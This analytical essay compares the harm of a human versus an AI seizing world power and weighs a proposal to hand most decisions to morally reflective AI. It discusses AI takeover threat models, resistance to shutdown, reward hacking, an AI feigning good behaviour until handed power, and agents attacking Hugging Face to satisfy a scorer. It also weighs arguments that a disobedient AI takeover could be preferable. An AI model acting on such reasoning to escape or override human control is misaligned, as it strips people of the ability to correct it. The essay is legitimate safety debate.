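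Even on Barnett's figures, it is doubtful that a total utilitarian should be neutral. Suppose there is a 60% chance that alignment improves the future by some amount *X* and a 40% chance that it makes the future worse by the same amount. The expected gain is

0.6X − 0.4X = 0.2X.

If *X* is the well-being of trillions of future minds, a fifth of it is still enormous. The result would be neutral only if the possible loss were one and a half times the possible gain. Barnett thinks people should be very cautious about basing such important decisions on weak intuitions, and he also gives weight to people alive today, who would lose a lot from a long delay. Both reasons are sensible, but the second does not come from total utilitarianism.

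Greenblatt drew a more radical conclusion from Barnett's premises. If people would waste most of the universe's resources on themselves, and unaligned AI would do about as well, but only by accident, then both would leave a massive amount of value unrealised. Someone who believed this, he said, should be very excited about persuading humanity to voluntarily hand most of its resources to a carefully designed AI whose moral views people could agree were reasonable. The case for such a handoff depends on how well people could choose their successor.

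## Davidson's comparison of a human and an AI seizing power

Barnett compared humanity as a whole with AI systems in general. In a January 2025 note that he describes as rough, Tom Davidson asks the narrower question of whether a person or an AI would do less damage if one of them seized control of the world. Davidson works at Forethought, a research group, and has also studied how a small group could use AI to carry out a coup. He regards both kinds of takeover as serious risks and doesn't recommend either.

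### Why an AI might be nicer than a random person

Davidson first compares a random person with a random future AI system, before either has tried to seize power. He expects the AI to do better by ordinary moral standards. Selfish and cruel ancestors often left more children, so people inherited a strong tendency to be selfish when they can get away with it. They also learn from experience that selfishness often benefits them. Parents and police discourage the worst behavior, but they can't read minds or watch anyone all day.

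Developers have much more control over an AI. They can reward it for kindness far more often than anyone rewards a child, and monitor what it does and even some of what it thinks. Davidson admits they may accidentally reward a very capable system for tricking them into thinking it did a good job. He hopes they can avoid this by starting with systems of roughly human ability and working upwards.

Companies also have a commercial reason to make AI systems behave well. A commenter on Davidson's note observed that restaurant chains often provide better service than individual owners because a chain has more reputation to lose. Similarly, an AI that mistreats one customer could embarrass its maker in front of millions. This is a good reason to expect polite products, but it would not restrain an AI that had taken over the world, because that AI would no longer depend on customers.

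Davidson's own doubts are about how developers will train later systems. They are running out of internet text, so he expects much of future training to consist of tasks such as games, programming and AI research, where a program checks whether the system succeeded. This could teach an AI to make progress minute by minute, to avoid anything unnecessary, and to dislike a clock that shows it is running late. An AI with mostly such drives might fill the future with efficient work that is nearly worthless to people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 while trying to satisfy a scoring program behaved somewhat like such an AI.

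Davidson expects AI counsellors and teachers to get a lot of training in kindness, and AI systems in logistics or research to get little. He suggests training an AI programmer in a simulated company, where it would deal with colleagues and customers, and evaluators would sometimes check whether it had been honest and considerate. Systems that do AI research may need such training most, because they may have better opportunities to take over than chatbots do.

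### Comparing only those who would seize power

Like Greenblatt, Davidson considers only the AI systems that would seize power, and he does the same for people. Both groups are likely to be worse than the average of their kind, but by different amounts.

He drew a bell curve for each group, with a line marking how bad an agent's values would have to be for it to seize power. The AI curve had a higher average but was also wider, because people know much less about what future AI systems will value. Some invented numbers show how this could reverse the ranking. Let the quality of people's values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let the mean for AI systems be 1 and the standard deviation 3, and suppose that anyone who scores below −1.5 would seize power. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average score below a cut-off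 *c* is

μ − σ × φ(z) ÷ Φ(z), where z = (c − μ) ÷ σ.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below it. The averages for people and AI systems are

0 − 1 × 0.130 ÷ 0.067 ≈ −1.9

1 − 3 × 0.282 ÷ 0.202 ≈ −3.2.

So the AI systems are better on average, but those that seize power are much worse than the people who do. About 20% of the AI systems fall below the line, compared with 7% of the people. The result comes from the AI systems' wider spread. If their standard deviation were also 1, those below the line would average −1.8, slightly better than the people.

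### Disobedient but kind

Davidson then argues that this line is in the wrong place, because whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect the law, property and other people's freedom, and less on what they want in the long run. "All consequentialists want to take over!" Davidson writes. Consequentialists here are agents that judge actions only by their results. Control of the world could be as useful to someone who wants to end poverty as to someone who wants to enslave everyone.

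An AI takeover would therefore mainly show that developers had failed to make the system corrigible. This might be only weak evidence that they had also failed to give it good values. Some researchers, notably at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have argued that corrigibility is unnatural. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. So training an AI to be obedient could fail even if training it to be kind had worked.

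Suppose that the AI systems that take over are the least corrigible 20%. The lowest fifth of a normal distribution averages 1.4 standard deviations below the mean. If corrigibility has a correlation of ρ with the quality of an AI's values, the average score of these systems is

1 − 3 × 1.4 × ρ = 1 − 4.2ρ.

With a correlation of 0.2, the average score is about +0.2, which is better than an ordinary person's. The correlation would have to reach about 0.7 before these systems were as bad as the people who scored −1.9.

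This calculation is a little unfair to people, because it still selects them for bad values while selecting AI systems for disobedience. Human usurpers may also differ from other people mainly in their willingness to break rules, and some of them sincerely believe in a good cause. If they are the least law-abiding 7% of people, their average score is −1.9 multiplied by the correlation between respect for the law and good values. The table shows how much the assumptions matter:

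| How usurpers differ from others | Average person who seizes power | Average AI that seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| Both have worse values | −1.9 | −3.2 |
| People have worse values and AI systems are less corrigible (correlation 0.2) | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| Both are less willing to obey rules (correlation 0.2) | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Both are less willing to obey rules (correlation 0.5) | −1.0 | −1.1 |

If the correlation is the same for both groups, the AI systems become worse than the humans once it exceeds about 0.44. Nobody has measured either correlation. The spread of bad behaviour after narrow fine-tuning suggests that an AI's virtues may fail together, which would favour the human usurper. But one commenter pointed out that the most relevant AI takeovers are those in which people only just failed to align the system, since these are the ones they might have prevented. Such an AI is more likely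 to have kept some human values.

### What people have done with power

Historical death tolls provide a rough check on the human side of these calculations. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and co-authors counted 116 events since 1800 in which intentional mass violence killed more than 100,000 people. Together these events killed 266 million people, 181 million of them (68%) in the ten worst.

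They then looked at who was responsible in the events that killed more than 500,000 people, which caused 253 million deaths:

| Responsible group | Deaths | Share of the 253 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fanatical actors | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | – | Less than 3% |

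The first two rows of the table group deaths by motive and the other three group them by type of government, so the same deaths appear in both parts. Totalitarian regimes were responsible for 138 million of the 174 million deaths caused by fanatics.

Althaus and co-authors define fanatics as people who are certain they are right, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. They found that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the atrocities of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Of the other two, they attribute the First World War mainly to competition between states and King Leopold's rule of the Congo mainly to greed.

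Other scholars' estimates are similar. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, estimates that mass killings have caused 80 to 200 million deaths since 1900. Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, cites an estimate of 60 to 150 million for the twentieth century, compared with 34 million deaths in battle. The total of 266 million is higher partly because it also covers the nineteenth century and wars.

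### Which deaths to count

The 69% figure depends on several judgement calls. Althaus and co-authors wanted to know what people value for its own sake, so they tried to count only intentional killing. They included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because they think Stalin made it worse on purpose, but left out the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million.

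Adding both famines would raise the total from 253 million to about 311 million. If neither counted as the work of fanatics, their share would fall to

174 ÷ 311 ≈ 56%.

If the Great Leap Forward did count, the share would be 66%. Fanatics would be responsible for most of the deaths either way.

The list also leaves out the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed more than 15 million people but mostly before 1800. It excludes farmed animals, although Althaus and co-authors call factory farming arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time. These exclusions make greed and indifference look less important than they have been. That may be reasonable for predicting what a world ruler would do, since someone with advanced technology wouldn't need slave labor, but it would be misleading as a general account of human wrongdoing.

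Death counts also leave out a great deal of suffering. North Korea's government has killed a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, but it also tortures prisoners and forces them to work in camps, and most of the country's 26 million people are extremely poor. A permanent world dictatorship might kill few people and still be terrible for everyone living under it.

One reader of the article's Effective Altruism Forum version objected that it pays too little attention to violence backed by liberal countries. Western powers encouraged the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and one million people, and supported them with intelligence. Counting only the people who do the killing understates such backers' responsibility. But even one million deaths would be 0.4% of the 253 million, so this case alone would hardly change the comparison between democracies and dictatorships.

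### Does history make human takeover look worse?

The ten worst atrocities killed an average of 18 million people each, while the other 106 killed an average of 0.8 million. A few people have therefore caused most of the deaths. The bell curve used above may understate this, because it implies that only about one person in 30,000 scores below −4. If people's values had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the average for those below −1.5 would fall from −1.9 to −2.7.

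A list of atrocities shows how bad the worst usurpers can be, but not how often such people seize power, because it leaves out those who took power and killed hardly anyone. To estimate how bad the average usurper is, researchers would need to count every coup and revolution, including those that only replaced one general with another.

Future usurpers may also differ from past ones. A fanatical cause helped Hitler and Mao attract millions of followers, but someone with obedient AI systems could seize power without a mass following. That could favour a company executive or security official over a preacher of holy war.

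### Conquerors without an ideology

Some critics doubt that fanaticism explains as much as Althaus and co-authors think. The Mongols, for example, killed enormous numbers of people but wanted an empire rather than a purer world. One critic argues that ending fanaticism might prevent another Hitler but not another Genghis Khan. He thinks many wars described as ideological would have happened anyway, citing Germany's resentment of its treatment after the First World War.

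Althaus and co-authors reply that Genghis Khan may have believed that the supreme god Tengri had destined him to rule. The critic finds this weak, since the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. Their other reply is more persuasive. A conqueror wants to win. He may be willing to bargain, and he has no obvious reason to torment people once they have submitted. A fanatic who thinks his enemies deserve to suffer may become more dangerous after victory, when nobody can stop him. This distinction would matter a great deal for a world ruler, who would have nobody left to conquer.

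The critic's deeper objection is that large imbalances of power are dangerous whatever the strong side believes. A kind ruler may change, and people can respond only if they still have some power of their own. The reply is that the values of the powerful make a difference, because the period from about 1990 to 2015 was relatively peaceful even though the United States was far more powerful than its rivals.

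Both have a point, and the critic's also applies to AI. An AI that scored +0.2 when it took over might score differently a century later, when nobody could correct it.

### Personality and power

Davidson expects people who seize power to have *dark triad* traits, which are narcissism (an inflated sense of self-importance), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy. Althaus and co-authors say that leaders of fanatical movements have almost always had high levels of such traits, citing Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot as examples. They suggest that narcissism may lead people to found an ideology, while psychopathy and Machiavellianism help them use the violence that leading it often requires. They also cite research linking these traits to support for extremist views.

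Historians have no personality test results for Stalin, so they infer his callousness largely from what he did. It would therefore be circular to conclude that he killed people because he was callous. The rulers used as examples are also some of the worst in history, and a survey of all rulers would probably include many who were vain but fairly harmless.

The evidence that the wrong people sought power is stronger than the evidence that power corrupted them. Hitler and Lenin both had dangerous values before they ruled. Hitler published *Mein Kampf*, which set out his racial theories and his support for violence, almost a decade before he took office. Lenin called for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906, eleven years before his revolution.

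How much this matters depends on how strongly a takeover selects for such people. In the earlier illustration, 3% of adults were malicious and were five times as likely as others to gain great power, which made about 13% of the powerful malicious. If they were fifty times as likely to use AI to seize the world, the share would be

(0.03 × 50) ÷ (0.03 × 50 + 0.97) ≈ 61%.

A malicious usurper is not necessarily a fanatic. Althaus and co-authors think that most malevolent people are self-centred and opportunistic, so others could probably make deals with them. Fanatics are harder to bargain with, because they may see compromise as betrayal, and some would rather die than give up their cause.

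AI systems could be fanatical too. Davidson thinks sadism and revenge are much more likely in people, since developers will try not to encourage them in AI and an AI with alien goals would have no interest in hurting anyone. But in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok made extremely antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Even if Grok hated no one, a more powerful system playing the same part might do harm. Still, human rulers have a long history of wanting their enemies to suffer, and AI systems have no comparable record.

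### Blunders and advice

Davidson also thinks that a human ruler is more likely to make enormous mistakes. For example, he might threaten to destroy a rival's cities, fail to convince the rival that he meant it, and then carry out the threat. An AI able to seize the world would presumably be too intelligent to do anything so stupid. Davidson considers this a very big advantage for AI.

However, Davidson also says that a person who followed AI advice could handle such situations equally well, and a person who used AI to take over would have plenty of advice available. The advantage therefore depends on whether that person would listen. Fanatics are bad at taking advice. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme suffered because its leaders rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and the Islamic State wasted resources defending the unimportant town of Dabiq because of a prophecy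 that a final battle would happen there. An opportunist who mainly wanted to stay in power would probably take advice better.

### Goals nobody intended

An AI's values might be good or bad on a human scale, or its goals might have almost nothing to do with anything people care about. Davidson doubts the second possibility. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AI systems will learn, so AI will care about things that people can understand. He adds that human values might also change beyond recognition. For example, people a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, but many people today would not.

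One commenter answered that systems trained by reward often learn goals their developers never intended. His example was an AI that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify rulers. Doctors tend to photograph worrying growths next to a ruler, so looking for rulers works well in training. He conceded that researchers could explain this goal in ordinary words once they had found it, but expected that to become harder as systems grew more complex.

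Another commenter cited attempts to explain what individual parts of a model do. When researchers replace a part with something that follows their plain-language description of it, the model often stops working properly. This suggests AI systems may use concepts that people do not fully understand, although better descriptions might solve the problem.

The tumour example is partly consistent with Davidson's view, because a ruler is an ordinary human concept. But a goal can be easy to understand and still be worthless, as filling the galaxy with rulers would be. Davidson's view therefore depends on developers giving AI good goals, and he thinks they will largely succeed.

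Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, commented under Davidson's note that this depended on how developers trained the AI. He said Davidson would probably be right if they used mostly human writing and small amounts of training on what people approve of. But he expected much more training on outcomes, like that used for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and thought this would make alignment harder. He argued that this difficulty would make takeover more likely and the AI's values worse if it happened. In the calculation above, the mean for AI would fall and the correlation between disobedience and bad values might rise, and either change would count against Davidson's conclusion.

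### Would a dictator keep people alive?

The same commenter who gave the tumour example thought that AI was much more likely than a human ruler to cause human extinction. Almost no competent person wants everyone dead, but an AI could cause extinction without wanting it, because many goals that have nothing to do with people could lead it to use up what they need to live. Davidson anticipates this objection, saying that some people may not care about extinction itself and referring to "successionism", a philosophy that welcomes the replacement of humanity. But few people seem to hold such views.

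An AI takeover might not kill everyone. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that an AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing people. In the rule for weighing harms against costs (w × h > c), *c* would then be so small that an AI might spare humanity if it cared about people even slightly. But it could ruin the planet by building factories as fast as possible, and keeping Earth habitable might delay it by about a month. The commenter put the chance of billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%.

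Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that people's plans shouldn't depend much on whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of them, since the survivors would lose control of their future in either case. That is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether to prevent an AI takeover, but it is less helpful for Davidson's comparison. A human takeover would also take away most people's control, so which takeover is worse could depend on how many people survive.

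Barnett questioned whether a human dictator would be much safer than an AI. Every ruler so far has needed other people. Hitler protected his inner circle while he carried out genocide, but he needed their help to stay in power. Barnett thought that if Hitler could easily have replaced anyone on Earth with machines he preferred, he might well have killed more than 95% of humanity. Conquerors are often indifferent to human life rather than eager to end it. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would be indifferent too, and Barnett saw no reason to treat the two very differently.

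The commenter replied that people need each other for more than practical help, because once they have food and shelter, most of what they want involves how others feel and behave towards them. A ruler who wanted to be loved or feared could be neither if there were no other people. He doubted that AI companions would be a satisfying substitute. Barnett expected them to be at least as satisfying, because developers could make them funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any person.

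If Barnett is right about AI companions, a dictator might lose his last selfish reason to keep people alive. But wanting human company doesn't guarantee that he would treat people well. A ruler who enjoys making people submit also needs them around, and they could be worse off than if he had no need for them.

The commenter also argued that tyranny leaves a chance of recovery, while extinction doesn't. Suppose that people have a 10% chance of overthrowing a dictatorship in each century. The probability that they succeed within a thousand years is

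1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If advanced surveillance and obedient machines reduce the chance of recovery to 0.1% per century, the probability over ten centuries is only about 1%. Past tyrannies often weakened when the tyrant died, but AI might keep this tyrant healthy for a very long time. If an AI takeover left people alive, they would also have some chance of recovery, but they would have to regain control from something much more capable than themselves.

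Davidson's tentative preference for an AI seizing power is therefore reasonable only if AI systems can disobey people and still care about them. If they merely have strange goals, a selfish human ruler would probably be better, because he would likely want some people around and understand what makes their lives worth living. A sadist, or a fanatic who wanted endless punishment, could be worse than either, and worse than extinction.

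## The 2026 proposal to hand decisions to morally reflective AI

Davidson asked which of two seizures of power would be worse. In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog argued that people should voluntarily give most high-stakes decisions to AI once they have built systems good enough to make them. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who writes about ethics and animal welfare and was a visiting scholar at Forethought, where Davidson works.

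He wants people to hand decisions only to AI systems that think hard about moral questions and change their values when they meet a good argument. A reader who opposes any handoff could still agree that, if one is going to happen, these are the systems to choose.

He rejects several other kinds of handoff. He would not give control to AI systems that preserved today's human values forever, which he compares to the ancient Egyptians forcing their values on every later society. He also opposes giving it to companies' profit-maximising systems or to misaligned AI. He doesn't consider a long period of reflection enough, because an AI could reflect and still arrive at values that are neither true nor human.

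### Why AI might decide better

His main argument is about virtue. Like Davidson, he thinks developers can select for kindness more directly than evolution did, and he sees no obvious limit to how compassionate or honourable an AI could be. He suspects he would prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to do the job. He also thinks AI systems are already nicer and more reflective than people, which is a generous reading of the evidence, given how OpenAI's agents treated Hugging Face. The same control over an AI's character would also let developers give it any degree of vice.

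He also expects AI to be more intelligent than humans and much faster. Future decision-makers may have to divide up distant galaxies without wasting them in a race, or stop a small group from threatening a whole civilisation. Some of these decisions may have to be made before a human official has time to read about them.

Speed and intelligence are good reasons to use AI, but they don't favour a morally independent AI over an obedient one. An intent-aligned system could react just as quickly while following instructions people gave it in advance. The case for letting an AI overrule people therefore depends mostly on the AI having better values.

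### What a moral mistake could cost

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the future could lose almost all its value through a single philosophical error. One of his examples concerns how to judge populations of different sizes. Unlike total utilitarianism, a *critical-level theory* says that an extra life improves the world only if its well-being is above some threshold *k*, so it ranks worlds by

(w₁ − k) + (w₂ − k) + … + (wₙ − k).

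Suppose a region of space could support either ten trillion people with a well-being of 1 each or one billion people with a well-being of 100 each, and let *k* be 10:

| World | Total utilitarianism | Critical-level theory |
|---|---|---|
| Ten trillion people at 1 | 10 trillion | −90 trillion |
| One billion people at 100 | 0.1 trillion | 0.09 trillion |

A total utilitarian would say that the smaller world wastes 99% of what was possible, while a critical-level theorist would say that the larger one is much worse than empty space. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades, and he doubts that ordinary politics will settle it.

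He takes this as a reason to put excellent philosophers in charge. But it is also a reason to fear a confident philosopher with the wrong theory, who might fill the galaxy with the wrong kind of world. He responds that the AI should pursue whatever is objectively best only if it finds that there are moral facts. If there are none, it should act as a parliament in which each theory gets seats in proportion to the supporters it would have after careful reflection. For instance, total utilitarians might get 50% of the seats, critical-level theorists 20%, and people who see no moral reason to create extra happy lives 30%.

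He guesses that a world run by such a compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world. He also guesses that the world people would drift into without a handoff would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. Taking his upper limits, call these three worlds 100, 10 and 1. If an AI aiming for the compromise succeeds with probability *q* and a failure is worth nothing, handing off is better when

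10q > 1,

so a chance of just over 10% is enough. But a failed handoff could be much worse than nothing. If it would be as bad as the compromise would be good, the condition becomes

10q − 10(1 − q) > 1,

and *q* has to be above 55%. Someone could accept his whole ranking of futures and still refuse, because he agrees that giving a misaligned AI control of the world would be extremely bad.

### Indifference without malice

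The essay's argument depends on human failings, but Bentham's Bulldog says very little about cruelty and never argues that people want others to suffer. He mentions punishment only in a quotation from the philosopher Evan Williams, who lists the torture of criminals, slavery-like exploitation of foreigners and unnecessary wars among the crimes of past societies. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be very suspicious if ours were the first society without moral errors on that scale.

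His main complaint is human indifference. He argues that almost all sentient beings are wild animals, and that people give them no weight in most decisions, mainly because they have never thought about the matter. He doubts that thinking about it would help much. He expects that most people wouldn't care even if a superintelligent AI told them that wild-animal suffering was enormously important, just as people who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely stop. In his view, people care about particular causes that move them but have little desire to do whatever turns out to be right.

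In the rule for weighing harms against costs (w × h > c), an AI adviser can correct people's estimate of the harm *h*, but it can't make them increase *w*, the weight they give that harm. The 2026 proposal therefore argues that good advice won't be enough. Students who took a class on the ethics of meat cut back on meat only a little, which partly supports this view.

He seems too pessimistic about wild animals, though. In the British survey, people strongly supported vaccinating and healing them, and objected mainly to changing their genes. They might accept an AI's plan to eliminate a parasite but reject a plan to genetically alter lions.

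He proposes a deal that would make human indifference matter less. Humans would keep full control of the solar system, and AI would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Since few people have plans for distant galaxies, both sides could get most of what they want. The deal would protect minds that may never exist, but it would not help the animals whose treatment makes human values look so bad, such as factory-farmed chickens. He accepts moral errors in the solar system in exchange for better values almost everywhere else.

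### Six conditions

Before people hand over most critical decisions, he wants AI systems to meet six conditions:

| Condition | What he would look for |
|---|---|
| Alignment | The AI behaves well even when it has an important opportunity to misbehave, or researchers can examine its motives directly |
| Philosophical aptitude | Professional philosophers rate it above the best human philosophers, and it sometimes reaches views that nobody holds |
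| No lock-in | It goes on revising its values in response to new evidence |
| Coherence | Its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | It is immensely more capable than people before it takes over most decisions |
| Testing | It has done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company, and people have consulted it on major decisions for some time |

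He says current systems fail the test of coherence, and he wants an early handoff to be reversible, perhaps through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. In a podcast interview, he and Forethought's Fin Moorhouse discussed whether to "tie ourselves to the mast" instead, as Odysseus did so that he could not act on a temptation he expected.

The proposal faces a problem whether or not people can reverse the handoff. Handing over decisions matters most when the AI does something right that people oppose, which is also when they would be most tempted to take control back. If they can take it back, the AI is little more than a very persuasive adviser, but an irreversible handoff would require them to choose the right AI on the first attempt.

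He answers part of this worry by pointing out that leaving power with people is risky too, since humans have locked in terrible institutions for centuries. That is true, but leaving power with people is easier to undo. People who keep control this year can give it away next year, but they may be unable to make a far more intelligent system return it, whatever the law says.

### The amateur and the chess champion

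One alternative is to let AI make proposals and let people veto the ones they dislike. Bentham's Bulldog objects that giving a beginner a veto over chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his play, because the better judge is usually right when the two disagree.

"Usually" is not enough to settle the matter, because mistakes differ in size. Suppose that 99% of an AI's proposals are good and would each produce a benefit of 1, while the other 1% are disasters that would each do 1,000 units of harm. People are poor judges, so they wrongly veto half of the good proposals and catch only a fifth of the disasters. Per proposal, the veto prevents an average harm of

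0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 2

and sacrifices an average benefit of

0.99 × 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.5.

People are right to keep the power to veto, even though more than 99% of the vetoes are mistakes. In chess, the worst result of a bad move is losing the game.

Bentham's Bulldog could reply that the benefits of good proposals are also enormous. If people veto a plan that would have saved a galaxy full of minds from misery, the lost benefit is perhaps millions rather than 1. The value of a veto therefore depends on whether the biggest mistakes are more likely to come from what an AI does or from what people stop it from doing. A veto also can't help when there is no time to use it, though people could let an AI act alone in emergencies and keep the veto for slower decisions, such as how to use another star.

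### Who can judge a better philosopher?

To choose a wise AI, people would have to recognise wisdom greater than their own. One reader had an AI system critique the essay and posted the result, which called this requirement a fatal flaw. According to the critique, philosophers can't test whether an AI has solved population ethics because they don't know the answer themselves.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. Many people can see that Derek Parfit was a brilliant philosopher without being able to write his books. Bentham's Bulldog therefore suggests an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers would judge AI systems by the quality of their reasoning and train one slightly better than themselves. That AI would judge and train the next, and so on.

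Mistakes could accumulate on the way up. If each generation had a 95% chance of picking a better reasoner instead of a merely more persuasive one, the chance that twenty in a row would choose correctly is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

At 99% per generation, it would be 82%. Moorhouse doubted that this kind of self-evaluation works well enough. Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several ladders and trusting the conclusions they agree on. But AI systems that learned from the same human writing could agree because they all picked up the same error.

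Bentham's Bulldog thinks a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman may be more promising. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that form beliefs in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions, while another preferred simple theories. People would compare the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask the most accurate ones about ethics. He admits that this may fail because good moral judgement could depend on starting with the right intuitions, so an AI that predicted every election correctly might still see nothing wrong with torture.

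He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. He ranks current models' philosophical answers below those of doctoral students and above those of most undergraduates. Even if progress stopped at somewhat better versions of these models, he thinks those versions would make wiser decisions than people do.

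Both plans measure skill at philosophy, but a skilled philosopher can be a bad person. Another commenter doubted that an AI could take life seriously if it had no body and could not die. Bentham's Bulldog replied that people should hand over decisions only if they have guarantees on this point. He adds in a follow-up that if moral understanding requires consciousness, people should build conscious AI systems to do the reflecting.

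He expects people to find out eventually whether an AI has hidden bad motives. In 500 years, he writes, "we'll either know if we've solved alignment or be dead". He reasons that a misaligned superintelligence could probably kill or disempower everyone, so if people are still in charge, it must be aligned. But people might also survive because they had kept the system under control or because it was waiting for them to hand over power voluntarily. In those cases, centuries of good behaviour would be a poor guide to what it would do after the handoff.

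### Where reflection might lead

A sincere and brilliant AI might conclude that the best future is one that almost everyone would hate. For example, it might accept the *repugnant conclusion*, which is that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that an AI might advise people to create that world but expects that they would refuse.

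He compares this to a man about to drink poison without knowing it. The man has a reason not to drink, because he wouldn't want to if he knew more. In the same way, people have a reason to pursue what they would value if they had thought longer. But the man already wants to live, and learning about the poison only helps him do that. An AI that tells people to create trillions of dreary lives is asking them to change what they want.

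His argument about change over time is better. Like Barnett, he compares AI with future generations. Today's values will drift unless someone locks them in, and over millions of years they will probably become unrecognisable. He would rather they changed through careful argument than through whichever values spread fastest. This is persuasive about the very distant future, but less so about the next few centuries.

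Another commenter objected that the essay assumes there are moral truths to find, and challenged Bentham's Bulldog to name the latest one anybody has discovered. Bentham's Bulldog pointed to his compromise, which doesn't require moral truths. The commenter then doubted that an AI could find out what ten billion people value. He said that people often tell him why he voted for Brexit, and they are always wrong. Another reader suggested a census of values. That might help, but a questionnaire could not easily show what people would think after years of reflection.

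The commenter also asked why the richest 1% would agree to a compromise that might take most of their wealth. Bentham's Bulldog expects some groups to accept a deal because each believes an impartial AI would side with it. Those deals could collapse once the AI announced its conclusions, so the parties would have to bind themselves in advance.

### A quadrillion digital minds

Much of the argument depends on how many minds might one day exist on computers. The proposal cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times as many of these minds as humans, though it cautions against taking the figure literally. If handing decisions to AI made even a small share of these minds better off, it would help billions of them for each person who lost political influence.

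The number is so large that doubts about it hardly change the result. If there is only a one-in-a-million chance that digital minds will be conscious and so numerous, the expected number per human is still

10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁹,

or one billion. This makes the argument hard to refute with evidence, which is a good reason to be suspicious of it. Any proposal that might benefit digital minds could be defended with the same multiplication, including a proposal to keep humans in charge until they understand consciousness better.

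One critic in the comments questioned whether there would be so many digital minds. He argued that developers might prefer a few enormous ones, much as a homeowner would rather call one repairman who can fix everything than a plumber, an electrician and a heating engineer. He added that a single giant mind might matter only as much as a few hundred or a thousand people. Bentham's Bulldog answered that if there is even a small chance that a few people will create vast numbers of digital minds, nearly all expected minds are still digital. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that population size is only one of several ways in which digital minds could get far more benefit than humans from the same resources, which gives Bentham's Bulldog a further reply.

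He also uses the numbers to answer the complaint about disenfranchisement. If most future beings are digital, he argues, reserving power for humans excludes nearly everyone, and the only way to prevent a handoff is to deny these beings the vote. But people could also limit how many of them they create. A country that can't yet tell whether its computers are conscious has no duty to create a quadrillion possible voters.

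Giving votes to minds that anyone can copy would also be an invitation to cheat. The same critic warned that powerful people would mass-produce digital minds that voted for their interests. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AI systems under the control of giant corporations presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so they would not qualify. The critic answered that a company could build virtuous systems, wait for the handoff, and then alter them, because it would still hold the keys to their minds. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of this each year would add up over a thousand years to

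1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The essay proposes safeguards, including strict limits on who may create new AI systems. Governments could also require the leading models from several companies to agree on a plan before acting, while investigators check for collusion. The critic thought a conspiracy could still manipulate all the models, because only a few companies build them.

### The worthy successor

In a footnote, Bentham's Bulldog says he prefers a "worthy successor" to an "eternal hominid kingdom". Both phrases come from Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who wants humanity to create machines so impressive that people would gladly be replaced by them. Sigal Samuel reported on Faggella's circle in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), after attending his invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also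 attended.

Faggella described consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that carries it. He asked why people shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have better experiences than any human's. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes him as saying that "opposable thumbs" will not remain the locus of all moral value until the end of the universe. One researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he would accept the end of humanity, because AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Others at the event wanted to merge with machines instead.

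Vox calls people with these views *AI successionists* and reports that they consider it wrong even to align AI with human values. Bentham's Bulldog, by contrast, wants proof of alignment before any handoff, which he would prefer to make through laws, votes and bargains. He also wants humans to survive and keep the solar system. He never asks anyone to accept the possible extinction of humanity, which Faggella's circle considers an acceptable tradeoff.

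However, his plan rules it out more firmly than his arguments do. If billions of digital minds outweigh one person's vote, a large enough number would seem to outweigh that person's life too, unless people have rights that hold regardless of the numbers. The deal over the solar system would survive only if the AI thought it should keep its promises, though it would gain little by breaking this one, since the solar system is a tiny part of what it would control.

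Faggella's own argument requires successors that are conscious, and nobody knows how to verify that. If people died out and left the galaxy to machines that felt nothing, the flame would be gone. *Should The Future Be Human?* is more willing to accept AI systems as successors if they are also distinct individuals with art and curiosity. It points out that a machine that makes paperclips would study physics but might have no use for music.

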